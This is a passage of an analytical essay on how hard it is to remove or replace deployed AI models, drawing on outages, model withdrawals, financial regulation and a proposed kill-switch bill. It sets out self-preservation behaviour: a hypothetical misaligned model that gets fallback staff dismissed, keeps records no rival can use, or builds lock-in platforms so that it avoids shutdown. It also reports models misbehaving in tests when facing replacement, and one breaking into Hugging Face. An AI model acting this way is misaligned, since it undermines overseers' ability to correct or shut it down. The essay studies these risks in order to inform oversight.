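On 3 September 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed within hours of one another. A firm with automatic failover between any two of these companies could have found both down.

The confirmed cause was an outage at SpaceX's data-centre site in Memphis, which also affected SpaceX's partners. xAI is part of SpaceX. Anthropic is reportedly a large customer of SpaceX's data centres, paying $1.25 billion a month according to Clubic, which cites TechCrunch. A firm with Claude as its main model and Grok as its backup had separate contracts and model families, but both services depended partly on the same buildings.

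The cause of OpenAI's failure is less certain. Some people suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is conjecture, but the arithmetic is reasonable. Suppose OpenAI normally handles half of all requests to the three companies and can handle 30 per cent more than its usual load. If the other two fail completely, OpenAI runs out of capacity once 30 per cent of their requests move to it. But OpenAI could also have had an unrelated fault that day. Telling which explanation is right would require OpenAI's traffic figures, which should show a surge of new requests just before the failure if the conjecture is correct.

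OpenAI probably went down for some reason other than direct use of the Memphis site. In December TechCrunch was still speculating that SpaceX would like OpenAI to become a major data-centre customer, which suggests that OpenAI was not one in September.

An outage lasting hours is too short for anyone to migrate, so only backups that were already running could help. The confirmed fault would not have affected a backup whose provider did not use the Memphis site, or an open-weight model on the firm's own hardware. The earlier estimate of downtime with a gateway assumed that providers fail independently, but at least two did not in this outage.

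The overload conjecture, if true, also matters for removing a dangerous model. Firms test whether a backup model can do their own work while everybody else is using their usual provider. If a government ordered a large provider to shut down its models at once, all its customers would look for replacements on the same day, and the remaining companies might not be able to serve them. The Pentagon avoided this problem by moving one customer's work over seven months.

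### The cases compared

| Case | Notice | Fallback | Time to replace | What users lost | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months | Mainly OpenAI and xAI models | Just over seven months | Agents, workflows and Claude Code; some tasks went back to manual work | Staff, developers and an agency's chief information officer |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Three days at most | Another Claude model | Little or none | The newest models for about 18 days | Customers had no say |
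| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Immediate, but many users rejected it | A familiar manner, and for some a companion | ChatGPT users, successfully |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Newer GPT models | Immediate | The same | A smaller group, unsuccessfully |
| OpenAI models in Cursor, 2026 | 76 days | Claude, other models or a personal access key | Not tested | Apparently only new OpenAI models, until December | Cursor negotiated |
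| Outages of 3 September 2026 | None | Any provider still running | Hours at most, for firms with a working backup | Service for part of a day | Nobody |

Losing a model was not ruinous in any of these cases. The best evidence for the objection is that the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. Few customers could be harder to move, since the Pentagon had secret networks, slow approvals, a war in progress and staff who preferred Claude.

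But these losses were small partly because the old model kept running until the new one was ready. A firm that believed its model was dangerous would have to switch it off sooner. Suppose a replacement takes 31 weeks to install, as it roughly did at the Pentagon. If the old model stays in service and weekly output falls from 100 units to 95, the firm loses 155 units over the changeover. If the firm switches the old model off on the first day and human staff produce 40 units a week until the replacement is ready, it loses 1,860, or twelve times as much. Keeping the old model running avoids most of that loss but leaves a suspect model in service for 60 per cent of the first year. The Pentagon's losses mostly reflect a changeover of this kind, and the reply to the objection is strongest when only an immediate shutdown is safe.

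Access was also often restored. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in under three weeks, service returned after the outages, and OpenAI never cut Cursor off. People who simply waited were often right to. The agency official who delayed replacing Claude was also betting that waiting would work, and users who have seen several withdrawals reversed will be slower to start migrating after the next one. That delay would be harmless in a contract dispute, but it would waste valuable time if the model were withdrawn for safety reasons.

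No system in the five cases is known to have resisted its removal. At the Pentagon, people slowed the work down on their own, and the seven months are best read as a rough baseline for a large institution whose model, as far as anyone knows, did not resist.

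## The reply that dependence attaches to something larger than one system

In each of the withdrawals described above, users lost one model, or one company's models, and could switch to another frontier model. Some writers accept that any single system is replaceable in this way, but think the danger is that people could come to depend on frontier models as a group, a dependence that switching between models would not reduce.

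### Removal loss for a set of systems

Each member of a group can be dispensable even though the group is not. Someone with two keys to a house can lose either one without much trouble, but will be locked out if they lose both.

Removal loss can express this if it applies to sets. Let *N* be all the systems in use, *S* the set that somebody wants to remove, and *V* the value that users obtain. Then

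removal loss of *S* = *V*(*N*) − *V*(*N* without *S*)

The last term assumes that users make the best use of whatever remains, including human staff, and deducts the cost of changing over. For simplicity, suppose that changing over is free and that two models, A and B, can each do all of a firm's work.

| Models in use | Weekly output |
|---|---:|
| A and B | 100 |
| A only | 100 |
| B only | 100 |
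| Neither | 40 |

Removing either A or B alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 60. A firm could therefore test every possible swap without discovering this loss. Evidence about single swaps, such as the Pentagon's move away from Claude, has the same limit.

In practice the loss would start before the last model was removed, because providers have limited capacity. Suppose four providers each handle a quarter of the work and could each take on a fifth more, and that human staff do whatever is left at 40 per cent of the models' output. Removing one provider causes a loss of 6 a week, because the other three absorb most of its work. Each further removal adds 18, and the total again comes to 60.

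Game theory has a standard way to divide the 60 between A and B, called the Shapley value. It adds the models one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes when it is added. Whichever model is added first raises output from 40 to 100, and the second adds nothing. Each model comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 30.

The Shapley value of 30 differs from the loss of 0 because it averages A's contribution over both orders in which A and B could be added. Removing A while keeping B matches only the order in which A is added last. In the other order, A is added when there are only human staff. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit or revenue, since the shares add up to the whole 60, but it does not measure what an operator would lose by dropping A, which is 0 as long as B remains.

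The Shapley value can also stay the same when the removal losses change completely. Suppose A plans the work and B carries it out, and neither is useful alone. Removing either model now causes a loss of 60. Each model's Shapley value is still 30, because whichever model is added second contributes the whole 60. A model with a Shapley value of 30 may therefore have strong protection against removal or none.

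### How easy switching can weaken the fallback

The figure of 40 depends on people who can still do the work. If they leave, and output without AI falls to 10, removing both models reduces output by 90, though removing either one alone still doesn't reduce it.

Substitutability may itself encourage firms to let those people go. Suppose the insurer could keep some trained claims handlers for 10 a year, and they would save it 400 if AI became unavailable for a long period. With one provider and a 5 per cent chance of such a failure each year, the handlers save 20 a year on average, so they are worth keeping. With two providers that fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent and the average saving is only 1, so it would be sensible for the insurer to let the handlers go. It might also hand more work to AI, since a second provider makes that seem safe.

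But if both providers have a 3 per cent chance of failing together each year, the handlers would have saved 12 a year and dismissing them was a mistake. The outages of 3 September, when one data-centre fault affected both Claude and Grok, are a reason to doubt that the providers' failures are independent.

This argument is about firms' incentives, and nobody seems to have tested whether firms that can switch easily keep fewer people who can do the work. *The AI Substitution Trap*, a blog essay that also offers no data, describes how the ability could disappear. Staff get more done with AI, managers conclude that they need fewer staff, and the routine work that juniors used to learn from goes to the AI. After some years, few people in the firm can do the job or tell whether the AI is doing it well. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises a similar sequence from Subramanyam Sahoo,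 in which people delegate because they are less efficient than AI, lose their abilities, and become less able to resist.

The essay calls what the firm loses "credible exit capacity", the ability to change suppliers, rebuild the work in-house or carry on through a disruption without catastrophic loss. Termination rights, portable data and a migration budget mostly help the insurer move from A to B. To stop using both, it needs people who can assess claims. It also needs some of these people when it moves from A to B, because somebody has to judge whether B's decisions are right, so losing them would eventually make that switch harder too.

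### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how a whole economy might reach this position. Competing technology companies sell management software based on variants of one algorithm. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People enjoy cheap goods and struggle to show a court that anyone has harmed them. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they cannot stop the companies, which eventually use up resources people need to live.

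Critch then changes who does what. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports, but countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the web keeps running.

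The ending is the same each time, so Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue whichever people, companies or machines carry out the steps. He argues that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not be enough, because the competitive pressure to automate would remain. On this account, the easy substitution that lets a firm drop model A without loss would also keep the process going after A was gone.

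Critch's stories are illustrative, and he does not estimate how likely they are. Dependence is only part of what stops people from acting in them. The companies' facilities are also "well-defended", which Sourbut lists as a separate obstacle to unplugging a system. The version in which governments fear a civil war comes closest to showing how dependence can prevent action.

Critch allows that a group can sometimes be easier to stop than one of its members. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant, where persuading everyone to go elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one person to leave. Something similar could be true of firms. A firm that gives up AI alone produces 40 while its competitors produce 100, and it will probably lose its customers. If all the firms give it up, each produces 40, but none loses customers to a rival that kept its models. Each firm might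 therefore accept a joint halt that it would not attempt alone, if somebody could organise and enforce one.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to culture and government. They say institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour. A state funded by taxes on its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, whereas a state funded by oil can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI profits funded government, other states could become more like the oil state.

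Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could drift away from human interests without any AI system planning it, even while each system does what its operators ask. Replacing one well-behaved model with another would not help, since both would do the same jobs under the same incentives. They also expect people's ability to take the work back to weaken early. Once people believe that AI will take over a skill, firms and workers have less reason to invest in it, even if AI cannot yet do the work.

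Their argument exposes a gap in the removal-loss formula, which counts users' losses but not those of the officials who would have to order a shutdown. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might refuse to stop them even if its citizens would be better off.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply that describes itself as rough notes, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. People would still own the capital even if they no longer earned wages, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The more likely result is that a few people would become very powerful. The reply guesses that universal disempowerment in a world that had solved technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

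The notes also argue that a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. That is a good reason not to settle every detail of a response now, but waiting makes the models harder to remove if the fallback is getting worse. Suppose weekly output without AI falls from 40 to 10 over six years. Each year of delay then adds 5 to the weekly output lost by removing both models. Even a government that understands the problem perfectly in year six would have to retrain the people it needs.

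Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out organised resistance, which new technology has often provoked, from the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811–12 to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. They also assume much the same outcome everywhere, although countries with different laws and institutions will probably adopt AI at different speeds. If he is right, some places will keep more of their human fallback than others, and their experience could help the rest.

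In his account of social conflict, Jedlička also imagines defenders of the group, an "AI-loyalist" bloc of business owners and workers whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry's continued growth. Many of them could accept losing a particular model, since a rival's model would support the same jobs, but they would fight a halt to the whole industry.

Dependence on AI systems as a group might also be harmless. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigible AI, usually meaning AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve the problem. Whether it would depends largely on how much corrigibility requires. A system that merely allows its own shutdown doesn't reduce what people lose when it stops.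 A system that also worked to keep people capable of correcting it might warn them before their last claims handlers retired.

### Too many to fail

The closest economic model of group dependence comes from banking. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, imagine two banks, a regulator and outside investors. If one bank fails, the other can buy it and run it well. If both fail, only the outsiders can buy them, and they get less value from the same loans. The regulator can then sell the failed banks to the outsiders or use public money to keep the banks open.

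Suppose a bank can make a new loan of 1 that has an 80 per cent chance of paying back 2, so the loan is worth 0.6 on average after its cost. Outsiders would get back only 1.5 when it pays, so it is worth 0.2 to them. Selling a failed bank to outsiders therefore wastes 0.4. The sale also brings in 0.2, which reduces the public money needed to repay depositors. If raising each unit of public money at short notice costs the economy an extra 0.5, the sale saves 0.1. The waste exceeds the saving, so the regulator rescues both banks, although it would not have rescued either one if the other had survived.

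Banks that foresee this have a reason to fail together. A bank that survives its rival can buy it cheaply and gain 0.4, while a bank that fails alongside its rival is rescued and keeps prospects worth 0.6, minus the regulator's share. With these figures, both banks prefer to lend to the same industry unless the regulator would take at least a third. If it takes too much, though, the owners lose their incentive to run the bank well. The regulator would like to announce in advance that it will never rescue them, but nobody would believe it. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have the stronger incentive to copy, because a small bank can seldom buy a large one that fails.

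For AI, the surviving bank corresponds to a rival model, the outsiders to human staff, and the rescue to leaving unsafe models in operation. A government could shut down one model while its competitors served the customers, but it might hesitate to shut them all down. For the same reason, a promise to shut down every model with a certain fault might be hard to believe. Developers would then have less to fear from sharing a fault with everyone else.

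The comparison is imperfect in some respects. A bank's failure becomes obvious when it cannot repay its depositors, whereas a misaligned model may go on doing profitable work. Rescuing a bank preserves its value, but leaving a misaligned model running could make the eventual damage much worse. A government would therefore have a stronger reason than the bank regulator to accept the immediate loss. The banks in the economic model also choose to resemble each other because they expect a rescue, while AI developers may end up with similar models simply because they use similar data and methods.

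### Why this need not entrench any one model

Defenders of the original objection can accept everything so far and reply that dependence on a group of systems is a different problem, because it can develop without the intent that deliberate entrenchment requires. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents, with no single one responsible. Similarly, a modern country could hardly manage without electricity, but that does not mean any of its power stations has entrenched itself.

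Dependence on a group of models also does little to protect any one member. Suppose A persuades firms to dismiss their fallback staff, so that output without AI falls from 40 to 10. Removing both models would then reduce output by 90 instead of 60, but removing only A would still not reduce it, because a firm that distrusts A can give its work to B. A has risked discovery for a benefit that B shares equally and that does not prevent A from being replaced. If A is trying to stay in service itself, it would do better to keep records that B cannot use, although a trial swap could expose this. The calculation changes if A is trying to preserve something that B would carry on in its place.

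People can also replace the whole group one model at a time. They remove A while B does the work, install a sound model in A's place, and then remove B, so output never falls to 40. An airline can renew its entire fleet this way without cancelling flights, even though grounding every aircraft at once might bankrupt it.

The rejoinder is right that heavy dependence on AI is no evidence that any particular system has entrenched itself, and that operators can still remove one bad model. But to remove only the bad model, they have to know which one it is. Suppose the insurer learns that either A or B has been tampering with payments and considers them equally likely. If it removes only A, it loses nothing, but there is an even chance that the tampering model is still running. To be sure of stopping the tampering that day, the insurer has to remove both and lose 60 a week. Replacing the models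 one by one takes time and works only if sound replacements exist.

### When all the models would have to stop

Group dependence therefore matters most when the models share a dangerous fault, or when people have to stop them all at once. If B has the same fault as A, switching from A to B, however easy, does not improve safety. Operators have to fall back on something without the fault.

In the earlier example, a model might do damage worth 10,000 in a year, and removing it was worthwhile once the chance of that damage exceeded 3 per cent, because a safe rival kept the loss from removal down to 300. If both models share the fault, removing them loses 60 a week, or 3,120 over the year, and the chance has to exceed 31 per cent. If the fallback has fallen to 10 a week, the loss is 4,680 and operators would need to think the damage almost as likely as not, with a chance above 47 per cent, before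 they acted.

They may be slow to become that confident. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents make the same mistake, their agreement can look like confirmation that they are right. An insurer that used B to check A's decisions could take B's agreement as reassurance even when both are wrong.

Operators might also have to stop all the models together because they were cooperating, or because a fast-moving emergency left no time to find out which were safe. Replacing them one at a time would leave some dangerous models running while others were being replaced.

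But firms may not have to remove every model. If the fault appears only in the newest generation, they could return to older models. If these yield 85 a week, firms would lose 15 a week, or 780 a year, by removing the newest ones, which is worthwhile once the chance of the damage exceeds about 8 per cent. A firm can prepare by keeping an older model tested and available, provided that the older model does not have the same fault. It can also have staff process a small batch of claims without any AI every few months, so that they stay in practice and the firm learns how much it could still produce if every model had to be removed.

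## Whether a provider can become indispensable, and whether that would protect its models

A customer can depend on the company that sells a model without depending on any particular model. The insurer in the earlier examples might change Claude versions several times a year and still keep the same contract, access keys and files on Anthropic's servers. A rival company could replace Anthropic, so this dependence is weaker than dependence on frontier models as a group. But Anthropic outlasts each of its models, so the dependence has longer to build up. If customers came to depend on the company strongly enough, a government might hesitate to shut down anything it sells.

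### What ties a customer to a provider

Some ties survive a change of model and matter only when the customer changes company.

| Tie | If the provider replaces the model | If the customer leaves the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Continues | Ends on the agreed date, or earlier at a price |
| Security approval | May need a short review | Starts again with the new company |
| Stored files, conversations and memory | Stay where they are | Need exporting and converting |
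| Agent platform (a provider's service for running customers' agents) | Keeps running | Customer must rebuild the agents elsewhere |
| Cloud bundle | Continues | Continues, if the same cloud sells a rival's model |
| Reserved computing capacity | May transfer to the new model | Customer still pays for it |

Contracts and capacity reservations expire. Suppose the insurer reserves capacity for a year at 10 a month and wants to leave after four months. It owes the remaining 80 either way, but if it leaves, it must also buy 80 worth of capacity from someone else. If it can wait until the year is up, the reservation adds nothing to the cost of leaving. An agent platform has no such end date, and it becomes harder to leave as it accumulates the insurer's records.

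Buying models through a cloud provider can tie a customer to that provider rather than to the model's developer. Large firms often buy models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, sometimes with money they have already committed to spend on that company's cloud. If the cloud provider sells several developers' models, a customer can drop one developer without finding a new supplier. In a January 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues at a16z, 65 per cent of large firms preferred to buy AI products from established suppliers where they could, citing trust, integration and simpler purchasing. But about 80 per cent were comfortable with the model's developer hosting it directly, up from about 40 per cent in March 2024. Firms that choose direct hosting will be tied more closely to the developer.

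Providers can also decide who gets their best models. Besanson discusses Anthropic's choice in April 2026 to release Claude Opus 4.7 generally while restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. In his theoretical model, competition between ordinary models does not reduce the advantage a provider gets from controlling access to a stronger class of models. A partner whose work needs the restricted model has no replacement until a rival builds an equally capable one and agrees to sell access to it.

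### Market shares

The most detailed figures on large firms come from the same survey by a16z, an OpenAI investor. Wang and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the firms had OpenAI models in production and 44 per cent had Anthropic's, so at least 22 per cent used both. In a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, from the data firm Yipit, the figures were around 85 per cent for OpenAI and about 55 per cent for Anthropic.

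Anthropic had gained the most since May 2025. The survey reports its growth as 25 per cent, which could mean percentage points or relative growth. If the figure refers to firms with Claude in production, Anthropic started from 19 per cent on the first reading and about 35 per cent on the second. Either would be a large gain in eight months, which counts against the idea that an early leader can keep newcomers out.

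As with the OpenRouter totals, though, OpenAI could lose market share without customers moving any existing work away from it. OpenAI received about 56 per cent of what these firms spent on models, and the firms expected its share to fall. But they also expected their average spending on language models to rise from about $7 million to $11.6 million in 2026. If OpenAI's share dropped to 45 per cent, the average firm would pay it about $5.2 million, up from $3.9 million.

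A better measure would be how much existing work customers move away from each provider in a year, and how long the move takes. Neither set of figures includes this.

### How financial regulators measure replaceability

Financial regulators have had to define substitutability because many banks now depend on the same few technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets the EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Under Article 31, they consider how widely a failure would disrupt financial services, how important the affected institutions are, how much those institutions' critical functions rely on the supplier, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

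The detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, divide the last criterion into the number of suppliers in the market, the existence of alternative services, and the cost of migrating data and workloads. These factors correspond fairly well to the quality gap and the switching cost in removal loss.

One sub-criterion in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 5* is the share of financial institutions with no alternative supplier that has the "required capacity" to provide the same services for critical or important functions. The result depends on whether supervisors consider the institutions one at a time or together. Suppose a provider serves 1,000 banks of equal size, and its rivals have the capacity to take on 300 of them. Any one bank could move, so the share without an alternative is zero if supervisors consider each bank separately. For a shutdown order, the relevant figure is the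 700 banks that would have no alternative if all 1,000 had to move at once.

The authorities made their first designations on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with the registers in which financial institutions record their technology contracts. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, a law firm's summary, describes a list of 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms.

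Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Google, which develops Gemini, already belongs to a designated group, but because of its cloud business. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said in December 2026 that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future and were interested in joining. He gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to be on the list "sooner rather than later". The current list reflects the position in 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much banks depend on AI companies now.

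In Britain the Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators oversee them. Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* describes an agreement between British and EU regulators to share information and coordinate their response when a supplier that serves both markets has a serious failure. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, named reliance on a few outside suppliers as one of the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. It followed this in 2025 with work on how national authorities could monitor that reliance.

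Designation doesn't protect a company from closure, and it brings inspections that an undesignated rival avoids. But all of this work is meant to keep services running. It gives supervisors ways to prevent an interruption, but no method for deciding when one would be worth the harm it caused.

### Exit plans and the right to switch

DORA also requires banks and insurers to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to test the plan. Their contracts must include the necessary terms. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists some of these, including rights to end the contract, audit the supplier and get data back in a portable form.

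These duties apply to AI models. On 31 July 2026 the supervisory authorities issued a statement on how financial institutions should manage the risks of frontier models under DORA. The statement places no new legal obligations on the companies that supply the models, so it affects those companies through their customers. For example, an insurer that wants to use Claude for claims may have to show its supervisor how it would manage without Anthropic.

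The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" in every industry a right to switch providers. Providers can demand at most two months' notice, and must then normally complete the transfer within 30 days, or within seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers can no longer charge for the switch.

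It is less clear whether selling access to a model counts as a data processing service. The Act defines the term as on-demand access over a network to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. An API that runs a model for thousands of customers seems to fit, but legislators wrote the definition with cloud computing in mind and did not mention AI models separately. The Act probably covers such an API, but a court could disagree.

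Even if the Act applies, the insurer could take away only what it had put in and what its use had generated, such as documents, transcripts and perhaps an agent's stored memory. Anything protected as the provider's trade secret or intellectual property, which would include the weights, would be excluded. The Act could therefore make switching faster and cheaper, but it would not make the rival's model any better at assessing claims.

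### Retiring a model while keeping its customers

Even if a provider became indispensable, it could still switch off any of its models. Anthropic's published policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and a provider that had made no such promise could act faster. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, most users stayed with ChatGPT and used a newer model.

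The a16z survey suggests that firms move between one provider's models quickly. Wang and colleagues found that 75 per cent of Anthropic's customers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 about four months before the survey was published, and Opus 4.5 about two months before. Among OpenAI's customers, 46 per cent already used the even newer GPT-5.2 or its Pro version. Some of these firms will have kept older models running too, so the figures don't show how fast those models disappeared. They do show that Anthropic's market position belonged mostly to the company, and only briefly to any one Claude model.

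A provider may still hesitate to retire a model that customers rely on. Suppose the insurer can keep its present model for nothing, move to the successor for 20, or move to a rival for 50. While the old model is available, leaving the provider costs 50 more than staying. Once the provider retires it, the insurer has to migrate anyway, and leaving costs only 30 more. Because retirement narrows this gap, the provider has a commercial reason to keep an old model running while enough customers would otherwise consider a rival. This is one way that dependence on a particular model can protect it.

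In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was safety, because Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

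A model whose weights are only stored answers no requests, earns no money and makes nobody more dependent on it, although the company could run it again. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does, so a model that valued the preservation of its weights would have some stake in Anthropic's survival even after being retired.

### A provider too important to shut down

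The argument so far has assumed that the provider decides whether to withdraw a model. It changes when a government wants a model stopped and the provider does not. If hospitals, banks and public agencies all used one company's models, officials might accept its promise to fix a suspect model, even though they would have shut down a smaller company. The model could then stay in service because so many institutions depend on its provider.

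A bill before the US Congress would force officials to make this kind of decision. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu wants to prevent "catastrophic harm". The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

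These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users or shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident", which includes:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage;
- a system concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from the mechanisms that monitor it;
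- a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, since the government would have no access to its servers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so the Hugging Face break-in, which began in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, might not have qualified.

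An order under the bill would apply to a system, so the rest of the company could keep operating. Officials would not have to choose between tolerating a dangerous model and closing a company that hospitals rely on, so the provider's importance would do less to protect its models. The bill also mentions moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the same technology. If the earlier version is safe, customers lose little and the provider keeps them.

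Dependence on a provider could still influence the outcome. Homeland Security must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. The section on emergency orders has no such requirement. It requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which concerns the danger and not customers' losses. Officials could weigh those losses anyway, and would presumably hear about them from the company and its largest customers.

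The fines would also deter a very large provider less. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from the system, but only a fifth of the daily revenue of one that earns $36.5 billion. The government could also ask a court to enforce compliance, which a large company would find much harder to ignore than a fine.

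Because models are replaced every few months, the effect of the revenue test depends on what the bill means by "such technology." If it means one model version, a version released in March earned nothing in the previous calendar year, and the company selling it might escape the law until the following January or longer. There is no such gap if the term covers the whole model family. Homeland Security would have to settle this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment.

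Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Otherwise its supporters would have to reintroduce it, although Lieu will by then be one of the leaders of a Democratic majority. There is also disagreement over who should hold the power. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants the companies that own the models to control any kill switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. That would leave the decision with a company that loses revenue by shutting its model down.

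Even as a proposal, the bill gives firms a reason to prepare. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* warns that an order against OpenAI or Anthropic would instantly break agents tied to that company's API. It recommends that firms build systems that can switch to another company's model or to an open model on their own servers. Gartner sells this kind of advice and offers no evidence for its claim that disruptions are highly probable. But firms that followed the advice would have less to lose from an order, so they would have less reason to lobby against one.

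### What a model could gain from its provider's position

A model would mainly gain time. Officials who feared disruption might first limit its speed or disable one capability, and the model would keep working while they decided whether that was enough. If they ordered a full shutdown, the U.S. House bill would require the company to preserve the weights, because investigators would need them.

The extra time is worth less the sooner the provider would have retired the model anyway. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a government shuts a model down in a given year, and its provider's importance reduces this to 2 per cent. If the provider would never retire the model, its chance of still being in service at the end of the year rises from 90 to 98 per cent. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the provider retires it during the year, that chance rises only from 36 to 39 per cent. Most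 of the benefit goes to the company. A model would share in it over the longer term only if its successors carried on something it was trying to preserve.

A model could also try to strengthen its provider's position. Developers now use models to write much of their software, so a misaligned model could help build an agent platform that stores customers' records in a form only the provider's tools can read. Customers would have reason to object, but the provider might not look closely at a design that kept them from leaving. A rival provider's model that did the same thing in a customer's own software would not benefit from this lack of scrutiny. This is conjecture, and nobody has documented a model doing it.

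There is also no documented case of a government sparing a model because its provider was too important to lose. Anthropic's position as a leading provider did not protect it from the Pentagon's order or the export-control directive in June, although neither arose from suspicion that a model was misaligned. Stronger evidence would come from an order to shut down a model within days when hospitals or payment systems could not yet replace it.

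## Whether replacement models share the faults and goals of those they replace

Replacing a misaligned model makes a firm safer only if the new model lacks the same fault. The same developer's next version may have learned from the old model, and a rival's model may have been trained with similar data and methods.

### What a swap is worth when faults are correlated

Suppose any model has a 10 per cent chance of being unfit, meaning that it has a fault serious enough to justify removing it. If the faults of two models are independent, the chance that both are unfit is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If faults tend to occur together, the chance is

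*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is each model's chance of being unfit, and *ρ* is the correlation, which is 0 for independent faults and 1 for faults that always occur together. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both models are unfit is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent.

Suppose models A and B each have a 10 per cent chance of being unfit. If the correlation between their faults is 0.5, the chance that both are unfit is 5.5 per cent. But a firm thinking of leaving A usually has some reason to suspect it. Once the firm knows that A is unfit, the chance that B is unfit too is 55 per cent (0.055 / 0.1), compared with 10 per cent if their faults are independent.

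This can change where the firm should move its work. In the earlier examples, moving to B cost 300 and relying on human staff for a year cost 3,120. Suppose an unfit model does damage worth 10,000 in that year.

| What the firm does after finding A unfit | Expected cost, independent faults | Expected cost, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps A | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Moves to B | 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 | 300 + 5,500 = 5,800 |
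| Relies on human staff | 3,120 | 3,120 |

Removing A is right in both cases, but B is the best replacement only if the correlation is below about 0.2. Above that, the firm does better with its own staff, if it still has them.

Nobody has measured the correlation between serious faults in a model and those in its replacement. In related work, researchers have measured how traits pass from one model to another and how often different models make the same mistakes.

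### How a fault can reach the next version

A replacement model can inherit its predecessor's faults most directly through the weights. A developer can make a new version by training the old one further, and the new version then starts with everything the old one had learned, including its faults.

A fault can return through the training data even if the developer starts again from random weights. Suppose the old model learned to flatter people from users' ratings. A new model trained on the same ratings will probably learn to flatter them too, even without any contact with the old model.

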